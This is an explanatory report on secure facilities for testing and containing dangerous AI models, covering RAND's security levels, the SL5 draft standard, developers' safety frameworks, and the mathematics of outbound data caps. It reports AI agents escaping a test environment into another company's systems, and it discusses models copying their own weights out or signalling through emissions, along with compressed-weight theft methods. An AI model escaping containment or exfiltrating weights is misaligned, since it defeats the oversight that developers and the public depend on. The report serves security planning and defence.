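# Is There Enough Secure Infrastructure to Test and Contain a Dangerous AI Model?

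## What is high-assurance infrastructure for AI, and when would it be needed?

High-assurance infrastructure for AI is computing equipment, together with the buildings and working rules around it, that can hold an AI model securely and is backed by strong evidence that its protections would withstand a specified attacker. This evidence distinguishes it from ordinary good practice. The owner of a well-kept server room may have good reason to think it is secure but be unable to show that it would stop a foreign intelligence service. Frontier AI companies are roughly in that position. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* argues that laboratories and data center operators either apply the rules for traditional data centers or improvise their own, with no proven basis for relying on the result.

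High-assurance infrastructure matters mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because a few of them may be dangerous. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who described unreleased models as difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. The accounts are anonymous and give little technical detail, but Anthropic's spokesperson did not dismiss the worry, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

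### Weights, agents and sandboxes

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine what the model does with any input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files, and anyone who copies them can run and alter the model. RAND, an American research institute, warned in its 2024 report on securing weights that a thief could abuse them almost without restraint.

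Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference, and it takes place on specialised chips called accelerators. Encryption can protect a model's weights in storage and in transit, but the chip has to compute on the unencrypted numbers, so a model in use is always exposed somewhere. This is the basic difficulty in protecting weights. A company can make a model very safe by encrypting it and turning it off, but then nobody can use or study it.

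An agent is a model that uses tools to work through many steps on its own. The model only produces outputs, some of which are commands. A program around the model runs each command and returns the result, and the model then produces the next command. Developers usually have the commands run in a sandbox, an isolated and often virtual computer that limits what the code can access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of an agent editing a PowerPoint file. Because the model's weights are on the accelerators and the agent's actions run in the sandbox, securing one does little to secure the other.

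### Two directions of danger

One danger is outside attackers, who may try to steal a model's weights or sabotage them, for instance by adding poisoned examples to the training data so that the model later misbehaves when triggered. They can attack over the network, bribe an employee, or tamper with hardware before it arrives. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. They knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but a competent spy service would be unlikely to reveal one.

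The other danger is that a model working as an agent may itself act beyond the task and the machine it was given. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the extreme case, a model would copy its own weights to a computer that nobody is watching.

That extreme case combines the two dangers, because the weights get out whether a spy or the model itself sends them. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, as a kind of insider threat. Their document is a first draft of requirements for SL5, the top level of RAND's five-level security scale. They expect defenses against states to overlap substantially with defenses against such a model, but the draft contains no measures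 specific to the model. The overlap is incomplete because an outside attacker has to break in, whereas an agent under test is already inside and has tools its testers gave it.

### Four kinds of facility

An air-gapped system is a group of machines with no network connection to the outside world, so neither a remote attacker nor an AI agent inside can use a network to cross the gap. People, storage media and training data still cross it, and the data can carry an attack. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated checks and human review, but they concede that the best available checks fail against sophisticated opponents.

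A secure enclave is much smaller. It is a part of a chip or server that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner, which makes it useful to anyone who has to run a model on rented hardware. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed proof of which code it is running. In a white paper on the technique, Anthropic describes the purpose as protecting users' data, the model's weights, or both. An enclave cannot check whether the model's outputs are harmful, so if an agent issues a harmful command, the enclave still protects the computation that produced it.

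In a weight-security data center, the whole building protects the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes one version, for running trained models only. It divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. The design would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important components meet their specifications. "High assurance" refers to this kind of evidence. The SL5 draft has a similar inner zone, called a Weight Enclave (unrelated to the enclave on a chip), with a physical limit on how much data can leave, so that the weights could not get out even if other defenses had failed.

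A sandboxed agent testbed is a collection of sandboxes containing things for an agent to act on. For hacking tests, this may be a cyber range, a simulated network with weaknesses planted in it. Testers learn little about an agent from an empty sandbox, so they add software and services to make it more realistic, but any of these may have a flaw that weakens the isolation. Thiergart and colleagues address this conflict by keeping the weights in the Weight Enclave and running the experiments that AI models conduct in confined environments outside it, though still behind the air gap.

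| Facility | Danger it mainly addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped computing | Attack over the network, and agents reaching the internet | Insiders, tampered hardware, data carried across the gap |
| Secure enclave | Theft of weights by the machine's owner or other software on it | Harmful actions by the model; physical attacks on the chip, which commercial designs exclude |
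| Weight-security data center | Theft or alteration of weights, up to attacks by states | Harm through permitted outputs; harm inside the facility |
| Sandboxed agent testbed | An agent's actions reaching real systems | Theft of the weights, which sit elsewhere; flaws in the sandbox and the services it depends on |

No row of the table fully covers both dangers. A model that thieves would want and that could also break out would need a combination, probably an air-gapped testbed supplied with weights from a protected zone.

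### Three ways a dangerous model comes to light

**During training.** A model keeps changing during training, and its developer saves copies at intervals. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error, the unfinished model may already be acting as an agent in many sandboxes. Staff first have to stop the runs in which it can execute code or reach a network. They then have to find and lock the saved copies, decide which runs may resume and under what containment, and keep testing, because evidence at this stage tends to be limited.

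OpenAI went through much of this in August 2026. On the 7th, it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in its own safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and required its strictest safeguards for any work involving Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier company committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

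**In tests before release**, the model is more or less finished, and the developer still controls every copy if its security has held. It can withhold the release and let fewer people access the weights. OpenAI (2026), for example, reported in July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind that month's incident and closed it to researchers. Locking a model away like this takes little infrastructure, but working out how dangerous it is takes far more, because the model has to run with tools while experts who may not work for the developer examine it.

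That work is slow. The UK's AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. Tests with some manual work take one to two weeks. If these tests raise concerns, experts probe the model for several more weeks. A secure facility would have to keep the model running throughout, and possibly longer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic first judged too disruptive to release to more than a handful of organizations. The public version, with added safeguards, came out a little under three months later.

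After a model is released, containing it depends largely on who holds the weights. With a hosted model, customers send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the weights, so the developer can switch it off. Anthropic had to do this on June 12, 2026, when a US government order barred foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed that the apparent reason, a narrow way around the model's safeguards, justified a recall. It complied, but because it could not check nationality in real time, it cut off every customer. Access returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The episode showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model from hundreds of millions of people very quickly. In the first days after a shutdown, the developer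 still has to search its records for misuse and reproduce the fault somewhere safe.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, allow none of this. Hosting sites can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already on private machines. The developer also cannot force a fix on people who have a copy. Users can strip out the safeguards by further training, and a determined criminal has every reason to do so. A secure facility could still help defenders study such a model and prepare for its misuse, but it could not contain the model. Theft has much the same result, except that the developer may never have prepared the stolen model for public release. The strongest argument for building secure facilities early is that containment is possible only while the copies are few and known.

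In all three cases the developer may also have to notify the authorities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) compares the deadlines. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. A regulator could therefore learn of an emergency weeks before the slower tests show how serious it is.

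### Why testers switch the safeguards off

A released model has normally been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers block some of what gets through. An attacker may find a way past these safeguards, so testers who want to know what the model could do if misused have to test it without them. The AI Security Institute therefore asks companies for a "Helpful Only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and for the ability to turn off other safeguards. It also wants access to fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, to bring out abilities that ordinary questioning might miss.

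Effort of this kind changes the results a great deal. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common class of software flaw. Another team gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Because a test shows only the minimum a model can do, containment needs a safety margin beyond the abilities testers have already seen.

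The version of a model used in testing can also be more dangerous than the public product. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that evaluators' work might create systems riskier than the ones they received, which would then need correspondingly stronger protection. OpenAI has since measured part of this difference by repeating the hacking test from the July incident with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. Under those conditions, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

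Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, and that much of their advantage comes from special access to the model. Once the weights leak, attackers can search for those abilities nearly as well as testers can. Weak security therefore undermines a test's conclusions as well as the model's safety.

### Existence, quantity and readiness

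Whether the world has enough secure infrastructure is really three questions, and the answers can differ.

High-assurance infrastructure exists only if someone has built a facility that meets the need, so a sound design is not enough. RAND's researchers believe their proposed secure inference data center could be built now with proven technology, and they recommend it for emergency response, but they call for detailed design and prototyping next. The data center would also have fixed software and little connectivity, which would suit some emergency work but rule out much else.

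Quantity concerns how many models such facilities could hold, at what size and for how long, and whether the people who need a place could get one. Even an excellent site is of little use to a second developer if the first has filled it or if its owner admits no competitors. Hospitals and power companies plan for jumps in demand with surge capacity, which they can bring into use quickly.

Secure infrastructure takes time to prepare, even for a company with money, staff and computers. On August 18, 2026, a significant number of OpenAI's Astra workloads were still waiting to move into environments that met the new standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Outsiders cannot tell whether the delay came from a shortage of secure machines or of engineers to prepare them, and the two problems would need different remedies. Delays are much longer for SL5, the highest level of protection.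 Thiergart and colleagues hope to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and after that to let a company activate it within six months of deciding to. They say plainly that nobody can retrofit it at short notice.

Readiness also depends on someone deciding to use the facility. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and warns that containment may fail if a model gains significant resources before anyone notices. Participants in a RAND crisis exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) wanted a detailed response plan in place before the crisis began. Without one, a finished and available facility might go unused for days while its owner, the developer and the government worked out who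 should make the decision.

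## What do the published security levels demand, and where do developers stand?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the five-level scale for protecting AI models. It is based largely on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from frontier AI companies. The levels are derived from who might steal a model's weights and how. They don't cover sabotage, poisoned training data or misuse of a model through the ordinary product.

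### How RAND built its scale

The researchers found 38 attack vectors, or methods of attack, and sorted them into nine categories. Four are familiar from computer security: running unauthorized code, stealing or guessing passwords, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection. A fifth category, specific to AI, includes distillation, in which an attacker sends a model many questions and trains an imitation on the answers.

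The remaining categories go well beyond ordinary hacking. Attackers may get data out of an air-gapped network or pick up signals that equipment leaks. They may enter the building, tamper with a supplier's products, or bribe or blackmail staff. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover. The vast majority of the 38 vectors have worked in real attacks, and some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

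RAND then divided attackers into five classes by their resources and skills. Experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defenses. A countermeasure generally first appears at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it blocks. Eight vectors were out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for the stronger ones, so a company could defend itself well against criminals without having considered those eight vectors.

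| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, fairly frequent software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, tracking of every copy, mandatory outside security reviews |
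| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, decoys for intruders, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while in use, four independent layers |
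| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, mathematical verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, since excellent protection against hackers won't stop a bribed engineer. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

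The definitions also describe a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely" stop its attackers, but a system at SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop them. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. RAND has since become more optimistic about one special case, the secure inference data center.

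The security levels are only approximate. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND offers its lists of measures as benchmarks for security teams, not as a standard that a company could formally pass.

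Protecting the weights does not protect the knowledge used to create them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to research ideas, listing 44 attack vectors and defining a separate set of five security levels. An idea may be short enough to pass on in a brief conversation, so limits on large data transfers do little to protect it.

### A draft standard for the highest level

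The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wrote the draft SL5 standard. The task force's technical group has about 100 members from AI companies, government and data center operators. In version 0.1, published in March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They also assume the attacker can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

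A state would spend that much only on something very valuable. The task force mainly has in mind a company close to fully automating AI research. At that stage, the argument goes, a model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the answers the company can sell. This makes a severe standard more commercially plausible, because the company could cut its research network off from the internet without giving up its main source of value. Rival states would also have a reason to sabotage the research as well as steal it. The standard therefore covers the integrity and availability of models, research and data, while RAND's scale covers only the secrecy of weights.

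The document is an overlay on SP 800-53, a large catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists only what must be changed or added for SL5, so organizations that already follow the catalog can see the difference at once. But nobody could build an SL5 facility from this document alone, because the facility would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The task force has left the detailed mapping to later versions.

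Version 0.1 concentrates on measures with long lead times, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing an organization's capabilities. Security features in AI accelerators, for example, take years to develop, and customers can influence a chip's design only before it is finished. Companies would therefore have to begin this work now to meet the task force's target of 2028 or 2029. The task force's present goal is for switching SL5 on to take six months. Its earlier goal was slightly more ambitious, at three to six months, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that houses the project.

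Some of the hardest unsolved problems concern people. The draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, with stricter background checks and monitoring as access increases. It describes this as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but leaves open whether it is enough. Thiergart's *Security* (2025), a talk by the task force's co-leader, gives two objections to adopting government clearance itself: US clearance is too slow for the industry, and many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens.

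The draft's building rules are based on those for US government rooms that hold highly classified information, but the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility. If later versions keep that arrangement, a developer could declare its own facility compliant, and governments and competitors would have little reason to accept that as high assurance.

### What the companies have promised

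Most large developers have published a safety framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes the protections that should accompany them. Their promises on weight security are mostly looser than RAND's levels, and the company that gave the most detail has since withdrawn part of its commitment.

**Anthropic.** In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's 2026 rewrite, explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that a careful developer that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and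 loses the ability to do useful safety research.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. SL4 appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic suggests security roughly at that level for AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones, known as ASL-3, to more kinds of misuse. For automated research, it plans "moonshot" projects on security against the best-resourced attackers and much closer monitoring of its own AI development. Work on two moonshot projects had begun by April, according to Anthropic's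 *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). This research is necessary, but it provides no protection until it succeeds, and Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

Even the recommendation looks too low for its purpose. Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even in the hands of people backed by leading states. But RAND designed SL4 to stop only the standard operations of such states, and a model that can automate AI research is an obvious target for a top-priority operation. Thiergart and colleagues give such models as a main reason for SL5. Anthropic leaves itself some room, since it would adjust the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety agreement.

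ASL-3 is closest to RAND's SL3. Anthropic (2026) lists planned controls that resemble RAND's SL3 measures, including requiring several people to approve access to weights, using fake weights to expose intruders, and sweeping its premises for surveillance devices. But in May 2025 the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have or can request access to systems that process weights. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. SL3 requires protection against disgruntled employees, some of whom the ASL-3 standard now excludes.

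Anthropic still promises to wait in one situation. If it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise would not apply in a close race.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. An independent commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that High capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its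 response to Critical capability. A promise to minimize risk sufficiently does not correspond to any RAND level, because it doesn't identify which attackers the controls should stop.

After its finding about Astra in August 2026, OpenAI announced new measures and a new framework together. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes tighter sandboxes, network access and permissions across the company's research systems, and a pause in its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In its announcement on the new model, OpenAI also said that it was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and would give outside testers recommended security controls for riskier work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at that point. These steps are substantial, but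 most limit what the model can do and reach, and they give outsiders little idea of how well OpenAI could stop a state from stealing the weights.

Google DeepMind refers to RAND's scale more directly than Microsoft or Meta does. In its September 2025 framework, it recommended roughly SL2 for models that give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. It also warned that it might not adopt these measures unless other developers took similar ones. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft promised to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is close to SL3. It promised its strongest safeguards for critical-risk models, but conceded that security practices still had to mature. Meta's framework of the same month offered protection against hacking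 and theft without naming a level. For models in its most dangerous category, Meta promised this protection only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 texts show only what each promised then.

Such promises may bind companies only weakly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting practices that a competitor already uses. The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that phrases such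 as "may consider" left important decisions to the company.

California has given the frameworks some legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. As a side effect, vague promises are legally safer than precise ones, since a commitment to reach SL4 by a certain date would be much easier to break than a commitment to take appropriate measures.

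### Where developers stand today

No developer publishes a full security audit, so any placement on RAND's scale is an estimate. The most direct estimate comes from a May 2025 talk by Thiergart, who put most frontier companies between finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on parts of SL4, and some others much lower. Thiergart also said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A company that allowed this would fail even SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.

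This is weak evidence, because it is one person's impression, names no company's level, and is now a year and a half old. Thiergart also co-leads a project that exists because security is too low, which might encourage a gloomy view. But the project involved regular contact with the companies' security staff, which few outsiders have. The Institute for Security and Technology states more definitely that the best current practice at frontier companies does not reach SL5, the top of the scale. It expects that, on the present path, automated AI research will arrive before the companies reach that level.

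The companies' own reports add detail but don't settle where developers stand. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 includes a short appendix on the security of model weights and its notable controls. A cybersecurity blogger's reading of the next edition, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that hacking has no chapter or formal threshold of its own but accounts for more of the changes than any other risk, including changes to the appendix on weights. The August report also disclosed a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Classifiers do not protect the weights, but the episode shows that a company can sincerely describe a protection as working when part of it is not. Only testing by someone trying to break the protection would reliably reveal such a failure.

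Outside review is growing, but it still does not establish whether a developer could keep out an intelligence service. Anthropic's current policy requires at least one external reviewer when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits significant parts. The reviewer judges the company's reasoning and evidence. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its own procedures, and Anthropic says this review will not focus on substantive outcomes.

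Companies have good reasons to keep some security details secret. Anthropic removes details from its public roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, and a complete account of any company's defenses would be very useful to a spy. But a company could let a trusted auditor see everything and publish only the security level it reached. Military suppliers and banks already undergo examinations whose details stay private. Until AI developers do something similar, the most reasonable reading is that the leading ones probably have defenses suited to stopping capable criminals, and that outsiders have no good grounds to believe any of them could keep out a determined state.

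### What an auditor would be missing

Auditors do not yet have a standard for auditing the security of AI data centers, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). This NIST draft, known as SP 800-239, was open for public comment from July to September 2026. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and look for threats that the existing guidance does not cover.

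Several of the differences they find affect containment. An AI data center exchanges far more data with the outside world, because it serves customers' requests and uses external sources. Its hardware is so dense that parts fail daily or even hourly, which makes it harder to tell an attack from a fault. Administrators control each server remotely through small management processors, and an intruder who takes over one of these can operate beneath the operating system, at a level the usual defenses do not monitor. Accelerator memory that has not been properly cleared may expose one customer's data to the next. Like the SL5 draft, Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents among the possible insiders.

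Their remedies include stronger monitoring, checking every request, even from inside the network, hardware that verifies software before it runs, and human approval for critical actions. High-security sites could also limit how fast data enters and leaves. The draft is a foundation for later guidelines and does not grade facilities or specify an attacker they must withstand. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to a separate effort, so an emergency planner could not use even a final version to judge whether a whole site was secure.

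In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation published a gap analysis of the most widely used security standards, including SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. It looked for places where the standards' assumptions fail in a data center that trains frontier models. It found the standards sound for the settings they were written for, and much of their content still essential, but they were not designed for training AI.

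Traditional security standards focus on traffic that crosses the edge of a network, where a firewall can inspect it. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators inside the network, in volumes too large for the usual inspection tools. The standards also give too little protection to checkpoints, the portable copies of the model that developers save during training. Outside classified facilities, few of the standards require adequate protection against leaked electromagnetic signals, which the strongest attackers can exploit.

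The foundation recommends extending an existing standard with an overlay, as the SL5 Task Force has done, and treating checkpoint storage as highly privileged. It also calls for agreed definitions of incidents such as weight theft and sabotaged training, with a response plan for each. Plans are needed partly because stopping a large cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time, so operators who have not decided beforehand when to stop will be tempted to keep it running while they look for more evidence.

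## How would a data center built to resist a state attacker work?

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues contains the most detailed public design for a data center that could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Its barriers are nested, so an attacker who gets over the fence still has to get past the defenses of the building, the network and the chips. RAND's secure inference data center leaves out most of what a developer would want to do with a model, so there is much less to defend.

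### From the fence to the weights

The outer layers are fences, locked buildings and controlled areas around the sensitive rooms. They mainly give guards a better chance of noticing an intruder early. The draft follows US rules for intelligence facilities, which require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 if it is in approved containers. A cluster that runs day and night is presumably closer to the first case.

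The Red Zones sit behind these layers and are the only areas where staff may store or process protected information. Each has a continuous, soundproofed shell of walls, floor and ceiling, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Metal shielding keeps radio signals in, and special power equipment stops outsiders from inferring what the computers are doing from their electricity use. Every duct and cable that passes through the shell must preserve this protection. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones must stay outside.

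People enter through a mantrap, a small chamber between two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect anyone slipping in behind. Staff at the highest of the draft's five sensitivity levels may enter alone, but everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, needs an escort who logs what they do. Two authorized people must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them a top-level custodian, and the system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them. A spy then has to recruit two people instead of one, which matters because a private company's background checks are limited.

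Those checks start with a questionnaire modeled on the US government's form for security clearances, but the company can use only sources it can legally access. For the top two levels, it also interviews the candidate and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People with more access must also report foreign contacts and travel, and those at the highest level accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

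The air-gapped network can span several buildings, including an office in San Francisco, as long as every part is in a Red Zone. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so a flaw or backdoor in one does not expose the data.

The Weight Enclaves inside this network have a further layer of isolation and contain the systems that work directly on the weights. Each enclave must fit in one facility. Nothing runs there unless someone has tested and cryptographically signed it, and the accelerator checks the signature first. The draft also bans interactive coding there. AI researchers often write a few lines, look at the result and change them, so testing and signing every revision would slow them considerably.

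Racks that process the weights have their own shielding, specified to weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. One reason for the shielding is that Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model might be able to send messages out by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

Keeping experiments outside the enclaves also affects how an agent can work. A protected model can send out experiment code and get the results back, but it can act only on things inside the air gap. The code must not run next to the weights because humans have not fully reviewed it.

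In the staging area for outside data, detectors check anything a model might read, from training data and prompts to code and images. People then review all or a sample of the items the detectors hold back. The organization records which version of the detector checked each item so it can rescan old data when detectors improve. Anyone running the inner layers still has to assume that some hostile data will get through.

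### The cap on outbound data

A Weight Enclave has to send out answers, and any channel that carries answers can also carry stolen weights. The draft therefore calls for hardware that limits how many bits can leave per second, regardless of what an attacker has done to the computers inside. This works because a frontier model's weights are far larger than its useful answers.

A model with 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at one byte per parameter. At 1 gigabit per second, a typical speed for a fast home connection, an attacker could copy out the whole model in about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 185 days. The draft doesn't set a limit on transfer speed. Thiergart and colleagues list the right threshold as an open question and expect each organization to choose one based on its model's size and likely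 attackers.

Slowing a theft to half a year helps only if somebody notices it in that time. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) calculate a thief's chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection each day and T is the number of days the theft takes. They assume that a careful thief keeps p at around 0.1%. A theft lasting 185 days would then succeed 83% of the time. If the defenders could raise p to 1%, it would succeed 16% of the time.

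Compressing a model's weights shortens the time needed to steal them. Companies already compress models, but their compressed models have to run efficiently. A thief's copy doesn't, so the thief can compress the weights much further and repair the damage later. Brown and colleagues split the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short codebook, and repeated the process on the remaining errors. After decompressing the model, they trained it further to recover its abilities. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this method reduced storage to 1.15 bits per parameter and lowered the score on a general-knowledge test only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The further training used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

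They describe this as 16-fold compression, but that is relative to 16-bit weights. Compared with the one-byte weights used above, the saving is about sevenfold. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter. For the 2-trillion-parameter example, these figures give the following times.

| Storage per parameter | Total size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
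|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| 1.15 bits | 288 gigabytes | 38 minutes | 27 days |
| 0.1 bits | 25 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 2.3 days |

The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed weights of the 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, but did not fully test the model's abilities. Their 7-billion-parameter model also did worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, although they gave it much less repair training. A cautious operator should still plan for the 27-day case, since a state could spend far more on the repair than these researchers did. To keep the theft at 185 days, the cap would then have to be about 144 kilobits per second, or 12.5 kilobits per second in the 0.1-bit case.

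Even that leaves room for useful work, because text compresses well too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict the text, so that likely words take up fewer bits. Once the model has had some training on the subject matter, this shrinks answers to about a tenth of their size without losing any information. An uncompressed token, which is a word or piece of a word, takes about 17 bits, so a link of 12.5 kilobits per second could carry more than 7,000 compressed tokens a second. That is plenty for a team studying one dangerous model. However, the sender and receiver must make exactly the same predictions, and small numerical differences between their machines can ruin the decoding.

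The same researchers also tested a more extreme design, in which a small model outside the secure zone asks a large model inside ten yes-or-no questions, so the large model sends out only ten bits per problem. On problems the large model could solve and the small one could not, the small model corrected 23% to 72% of its mistakes on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But much of the gain came from the small model checking its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 23% of its mistakes with the large model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. The large model was also given the correct answer, which it wouldn't have in real use. The layered arrangement is worth testing further, but these results do not show that it could replace ordinary access to a dangerous model.

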